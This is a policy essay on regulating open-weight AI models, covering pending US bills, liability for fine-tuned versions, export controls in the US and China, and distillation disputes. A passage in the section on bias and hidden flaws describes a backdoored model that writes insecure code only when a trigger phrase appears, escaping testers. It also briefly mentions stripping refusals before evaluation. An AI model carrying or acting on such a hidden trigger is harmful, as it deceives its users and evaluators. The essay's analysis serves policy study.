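Trahan first introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July bill would have required any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. "Large" developers would also have had to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. To count as large, a company needed $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

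A backer quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Obernolte's office, argued that the spending test would let smaller innovators focus on building technology. The test would also have covered some open developers that the state laws miss. A company that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million would have counted as large under the July bill, but it would fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. If it gave its models away and earned only $20 million, the July bill would not have required an audit either.

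Of the three current proposals, the revised FRONTIER Act would probably change the least for developers of open models, because it sets no binding safety standards. They could publish a model after an evaluation unless the government used its power to block the release.

#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would, in effect, formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration's August framework exempted open models, so the bill would also extend current practice if it covers them.

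A regulator could license a closed model for a year, or on condition that its filters stay in place, but neither limit would work on published weights. A cautious regulator might therefore refuse an open model that it would have approved if it were closed.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It describes rules for frontier models in general and doesn't mention open weights. The three legislators released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

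Under the draft, evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before it gave outsiders access. That timing would help with open models, because evaluators could find a dangerous skill while only the company's staff had the weights.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Open models have recently taken four to eight months to match closed models' cyber skills. If that continues, developers could publish models with the hacking abilities of today's best closed ones about a year before the safety standards applied. Until then, the government could halt releases, but it wouldn't have the bill's evaluators or standards to help it decide which ones.

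### Whether approval and liability would end open release

Supporters of open weights can object that the SAFE AI Act would make publishing them impossible in practice. A developer would need the government's permission, and would then be liable for whatever other people did with modified versions.

The point about permission fits the MONITOR Act better than the SAFE AI draft. Hashim and colleagues say the draft requires models to meet government standards and lets the Commerce Secretary block any that seem unacceptably dangerous. A developer whose model met the standards could therefore publish it unless the Secretary intervened.

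Whether an open model could meet those standards depends on how evaluators test it. A realistic test would first remove the model's refusals. The gpt-oss model might have passed, since it passed OpenAI's own worst-case test in 2025. A model like GLM-5.3 would probably fail if the standard prohibited strong exploit-writing ability without effective safeguards. The standards could stop the open release of models with the strongest cyber skills, while weaker models stayed legal to publish.

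The liability rule could affect more models. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The rule would clearly apply if a business ran an open model as an agent and the agent broke into another company's systems without being told to. If a criminal ordered the same break-in, the criminal would have intended it but the developer would not, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts. If someone had fine-tuned the model first, the court would also have to decide whether it was still the original developer's model.

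If the original developer were responsible for every modified version, the cost could be very high. Suppose people make 10,000 versions of an open model, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing $500 million in damage. The developer would face an average bill of $50 million a year:

10,000 × 1/100,000 × $500 million = $50 million

These invented numbers show why a small risk per version can matter. A closed developer could raise its prices to cover such a cost and cut off dangerous customers. An open developer may earn nothing from the people who modify its model and usually doesn't know who they are. Most of the benefits of an open model go to its users, so a developer might withhold a model that would have done more good than harm.

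Dean Ball, who helped write the 2025 Action Plan, has drafted a statute with a different rule, under which anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies a model's weights becomes the developer of the new version. The original developer could then publish weights without becoming the developer of every later version. The rule could also discourage fraudsters and careless companies from making dangerous changes, if somebody can identify them.

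Ball's definition has two weaknesses. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the result anonymously can't compensate a hospital, so victims might have nobody to sue. A small business could also become a developer by fine-tuning a model on its own documents, even if it weakened the refusals only by accident. The EU's test depends on how much computing a modification uses, so it exempts that business, but it usually exempts the hobbyist too.

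A rule between these two would make the original developer liable for harms it could have foreseen and reduced before release. Any developer can foresee that people will remove its model's refusals. A developer would therefore have a good defence in court if it had carefully tested its model without refusals and found no serious danger, and a weak one if it had never run such tests. Developers could still release open models, but they would have to pay for the tests and for any legal disputes over them.

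The sponsors still have time to settle these questions, since Beyer said at the outline's release that they were seeking input from experts on the bill's text. Clearly defining whether a modified model counts as the original developer's or the modifier's would probably help open developers more than a general exemption, because they would know which lawsuits to expect.

### A safe harbour in exchange for open weights

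All three bills concern the dangers of releasing models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) aims to get American companies to publish more open models. The think tank observes that American companies publish them irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next one and often build on Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The leading closed companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

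Those companies also want something from Congress. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves, so they have asked for a safe harbour, which would protect them from antitrust penalties when they cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute would grant it on these conditions:

- A company that claims the protection must publish capable open-weight versions of its models.
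- It must do so on a predictable schedule.
- Each version must first pass an independent risk evaluation.

In return, the companies could work together on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. For example, a company that noticed thousands of accounts copying its model's answers could warn its competitors, and they could agree on a common defence with less fear of an antitrust case. But the safe harbour would not protect a company from a lawsuit over damage done by its open model, so it wouldn't settle the liability questions in the SAFE AI Act.

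The Manhattan Institute expects regular releases to reduce prices, because any company with servers can offer an open model and competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Defenders who want to run a model themselves would also have more American ones to choose from.

The proposal supports open weights and includes the advance testing that the August framework omits. The security risk also looks manageable if companies publish models much less capable than their best. The Manhattan Institute seems to have such models in mind, since it describes a wide range of open models "underneath" the frontier. An American model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would add little to what attackers can already download. But evaluators would also have to check whether it provided more biological knowledge than existing open models.

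Publishing weights would also make models easier to copy. A competitor could train on an open model's answers without needing an account that the developer could close, and no agreement among American companies would prevent that. The companies would have to accept that competitors could copy their older models in this way to protect their newer ones.

The scheme also gives companies awkward incentives when a model fails its evaluation. If a company lost its antitrust protection whenever it missed a scheduled release, it would have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Congress could address this by having the regulator choose the evaluator. If the company kept its protection, it could avoid publishing by submitting a model it expected to fail. Congress could respond by requiring it to offer a weaker version within a fixed time. Companies could still refuse the bargain if they valued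 their closed models more than the freedom to cooperate.

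## Export controls and restrictions on Chinese models

A federal testing law would have little power over a developer in Beijing, so American officials have considered trade rules, sanctions and limits on who may use Chinese models. China is also drafting export rules, which could affect which Chinese weights people can download more than any American law would.

### Open, Chinese and distilled

People often combine three objections to a model such as Kimi K3, though each needs a different remedy: anyone can download it, a Chinese company made it, and that company may have trained it on an American model's answers.

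| Concern | Who is at risk | What would remove the concern | Measures that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | Anyone an attacker might target | The developer keeps the weights private | Testing before release, delayed release |
| A Chinese company made it | People and businesses that use it | They switch to a developer they trust | Disclosure rules, procurement bans |
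| The company distilled an American model | The American developer | The company trains without that model's answers | Blocking accounts, lawsuits, sanctions |

If a Chinese company distilled Claude and kept the resulting model private, it would harm Anthropic's business, but hackers couldn't download the model. Hackers can download Nvidia's open models, which don't raise the same concern about distillation.

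Officials have sometimes used one concern to justify a measure that fits another. Tech Policy Press reports that, before the July open letter, some in the administration suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of Chinese models, as for any others. Testing would address dangerous capabilities regardless of the developer's nationality, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about distillation.

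### How American export rules treated weights

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. On January 13, 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that added some AI model weights to the US export control list, under 4E091. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the rule covered certain closed models but excluded any model whose weights were public. A developer could therefore need a licence to send weights to a foreign data centre, but not to post them online.

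The exclusion had a practical reason, which Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* explains: nobody can control the spread of weights once they are published. Requiring a licence before publication would avoid that problem but create others. Just Security warns that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access. It also warns that export controls do little about domestic misuse. Such a licence might also violate the constitutional right to free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to protect speech either way.

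In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule, arguing that it "stifled American innovation". This left the Commerce Department's control list without a category for model weights, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Thirteen months later, the department controlled two closed models anyway. It told Anthropic in a confidential letter that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners in the United States who weren't permanent residents. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

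Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issued the order |
| June 13 | Anthropic suspended access for all users |
| June 26 | Anthropic announced that it could offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies |
| June 30 | The department lifted the order |
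| July 1 | Fable 5 became available worldwide again |

The legal basis was doubtful. Under American rules, a company that "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But Fable's users send requests and get answers without seeing the weights. In 2016 the department itself wrote that potential access to a technology isn't a release.

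Officials could reply that users might distill the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to working out source code from object code, which a skilled person can do with a lot of work. Yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude object code. A lawsuit filed on June 23 also challenged the idea that using a hosted model counts as a release.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, handing over a model's weights would probably count as an export. But the rules exempt software that has already been distributed widely, so an open-weight developer could probably use that exemption once its model was online.

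### Whether GLM-5.2 shows that containment fails

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. *Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street, dates the release to June 13, while the UK AI Security Institute gives June 16. R Street argues that restricting access to one company's model doesn't stop the capability from spreading, because people can get it elsewhere.

The timing is weak evidence for this. Zhipu must have done most of GLM-5.2's training before June 12, so the order didn't prompt the model's development and couldn't have prevented its release. GLM-5.2 also wasn't a replacement for the blocked models, since it scored less than a third as high as Fable 5 on ExploitBench.

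R Street has better evidence from the spring. After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported that older open-weight models produced comparable results on the same code. The firms ran several models in parallel, which Aisle compared to sending "a thousand adequate detectives" instead of one brilliant one. The Japanese company Sakana AI later reported that Fugu, a system it had designed to work around access restrictions, matched Mythos and Fable by coordinating several models.

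These results suggest that skilled teams can make up for a weaker model with better software. But searching code where Mythos Preview has already found flaws is easier than searching code that nobody has checked. Finding a flaw is also only one step in building a working exploit. The strongest evidence against lasting containment is how soon GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

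So restricting a model can delay the spread of a capability by some months but can't stop it. The June order lasted 18 days, which was too short to test this, but it did hurt defenders. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days.

R Street also argues that such orders send customers to Chinese developers. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. But Chinese models are much cheaper than the leading American ones, so the ranking doesn't measure how many customers left because of the order.

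### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places where a government can block something an adversary needs. A government may still be able to block some of what a developer needs to make the next model, even though it can't block weights that thousands of people have copied.

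American limits on sales of advanced chips have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne. A company that can't buy chips may still be able to use them remotely. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

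Training data may be another point of control. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American firms are selling data to Chinese laboratories that use it in their models, and argues that existing law could stop these sales. Closed developers can also make distillation harder by checking who opens an account and blocking suspicious accounts.

These controls all affect a developer before it finishes a model. They would slow a Chinese company whether or not it published its weights, so they could lengthen the capability lag and delay the secret military models that worry Amodei. They would do much less to stop people from misusing existing models, because misuse takes far less computing power than training a new model.

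A July essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. The essay may be right about the long run, but defenders could use a delay of a few months to repair software even if China eventually caught up.

The most direct way to restrict an open model is to control whether its developer publishes it, and only the Chinese government can reliably do that for Chinese models.

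### American measures against Chinese models

By late November the Trump administration had threatened Chinese AI companies but hadn't restricted or punished any of them for their models, Reuters reported. Most recently, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Reuters' sources didn't know whether the idea was gaining support.

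Disclosure would let customers decide whether to use products built on Chinese models, and it would help the government learn where those models are in use. But the rule would have to define a Chinese model, and a label such as "uses Chinese AI" would hide differences in how companies use them. The coding tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained". Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved American service providers.

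Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker. Their November report called for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using a Chinese model made by Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. A procurement ban would cover cases like this if agencies could find out which models their suppliers use, so disclosure to the government would make a ban easier to enforce.

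In September an essay in Lawfare described a debate over whether to go further and make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This could backfire, because businesses like Airbnb keep their data away from China by running the models through American hosts. If those hosts withdrew, a business without its own hardware might have to stop using the models or send its data to the Chinese developers' services, while a criminal could still download the weights.

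### Accusations of distillation

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using many fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities on an "industrial scale", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. In April, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, made a similar accusation against China, and the State Department began raising the issue with other governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could impose sanctions on Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property this way. The FBI has accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

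The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the latest American plans by saying that politicising trade and technology will "only stifle global AI advances". In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Developers do routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. But this defence doesn't address the allegation about fraudulent accounts, which a company could prove or disprove with account records.

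Sanctions would at least fall on the companies accused of copying. Banning Americans from using the resulting open models would do little to punish those companies, because a developer often earns nothing when someone downloads its weights. A ban also would not remove the copied capabilities from weights that are already online.

### Bias, hidden flaws and attackers

An organisation that uses a Chinese model might worry that its data will go to China, that the answers will be politically slanted, or that the developer has hidden a flaw in the weights. It can address the data concern by running the model on its own servers, but Moolenaar argues that other risks remain.

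There is fairly good evidence that Chinese models are politically biased. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they have "some degree of political discipline" built into their weights. How much this matters depends on the task. The bias could distort a school's history lessons, but it will rarely affect a refund for a holiday rental. Users can try to correct it, as Thomson Reuters did when it retrained Qwen to meet its own standards for "safety, accuracy and neutrality".

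Deliberately hidden flaws are harder to assess. A developer could train a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and a tester who never used that phrase would find nothing wrong. CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 measured ordinary weaknesses, so they do not show whether its developer planted hidden flaws.

Amodei is right that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, but a procurement rule can protect an agency from faults in the model it uses. Keeping Chinese models out of a power grid's control systems is reasonable even without proof of a hidden flaw, because the damage could be severe and testers may not find the flaw in time. A nationwide ban is much harder to justify because it would take a cheap tool away from thousands of businesses that mostly use it for work where bias or a faulty answer does limited harm.

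### China's draft export controls

On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), covers technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters, among others. The ministries took public comments until November 15.

Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those listed as restricted. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, gives examples of both. Technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code would be prohibited, while technology that uses AI to help find software flaws would be restricted. A ministry spokesperson explained that the prohibited technology could be used against critical infrastructure and would be dangerous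 in the hands of non-state groups.

The draft treats the ways an AI technology can reach foreigners very differently:

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | Not controlled |
| A lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not controlled |
| Weights or research that are already public | Not controlled |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
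| A restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A restricted model on other servers abroad | Licence required |

Beijing would control the transfer of the technology itself but leave online access alone. The American order in June did nearly the reverse, trying to control access to models that never left Anthropic's servers.

China's exclusion for open releases is also narrower than the one in the American rule of January 2025, which covered all published weights. China excludes only technology that is already public, so a developer that wants to publish a new model containing restricted technology would need a licence. The ministry promises to grant the licence almost as soon as the developer applies, but officials would still learn of the release while they could stop it.

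The line between the two levels could cause problems for open models. GLM-5.3 can find flaws and write exploits, and a later model might do both much better. If officials decided that such a model contained the prohibited technology for generating malicious code, an automatic licence wouldn't be available.

Since October 16, and until the final list takes effect, developers must register before they export any of the listed technologies, including by licensing them for use abroad. They must report who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22.

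### Whether Beijing will limit open releases

China has sent mixed signals about foreign access to its models. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. On July 17, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China would promote its open-source models abroad (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*).

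Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both open weights and secure, controllable AI, and hasn't decided how to balance them. Some people took Xi's speech as a full endorsement of open weights, but Webster points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

Beijing has good reasons to keep models open. Open releases have put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped startups attract investors and talent, and put pressure on American companies' high prices. They also suit developers that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves.

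Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change this policy, because the government already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. When he wrote in mid-August, the best Chinese models were still well behind American ones at hacking. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights eight days after his article appeared, and Beijing evidently didn't stop the release.

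The October draft fits Webster's reading because it names AI-driven hacking as a danger but makes open release the easy default. Catherine Thorbecke takes a similar view in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), writing that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. The automatic licence is probably the best thing to watch. If officials began to delay or refuse licences for models with strong cyber capabilities, China would be restricting dangerous open releases roughly as supporters of the risk argument want.

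### Countries that depend on open models

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that China's long embrace of openness may be changing, and considers what this means for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to build and run AI under its own control. Many governments pursue this by adapting models that somebody else has trained. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of these involve large language models, and 40 of the 50 disclose how they built them:

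| Approach | Projects |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 17 |
| Built on an existing open-weight model | 19 |
| Both | 4 |

More than half therefore depend at least partly on an existing open-weight model. Some of those models may be American or European, so the number that depend on Chinese models could be lower.

If Beijing stopped open releases, these projects could keep using the weights they have but would get no newer ones. Released weights cannot be recalled, which protects these projects but also makes a dangerous release worrying. GLM-5.3 overtook its predecessor quickly, so a security agency limited to an old model could soon face attackers with much better ones. It would help the agency that attackers also lost access to new Chinese weights, but some would still have closed models or weights from elsewhere.

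A government could switch to a Chinese online service, which the draft does not restrict, but it would lose the privacy and control that come with running its own model. American closed models have the same drawback. The EU, for example, lost access to Mythos in June. Just Security points out that most governments and universities will never be able to train a frontier model, and that many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones.

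American open models are the most obvious replacement for Chinese ones. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI all publish some, and R Street argues that these could become the only option that neither the American nor the Chinese government controls. That would be true only if Washington kept letting companies publish them freely. Many European users have adopted Chinese models to rely less on American companies, but CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that this merely replaces one dependency with another. Switching to American open models would replace their dependence on Chinese developers with dependence on American ones.

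Chatham House recommends that smaller powers cooperate on building AI with limited resources. Even if they can't afford a frontier model, they could store copies of the best open weights now, share the hardware to run them, and train staff who can adapt them without the original developer's help.
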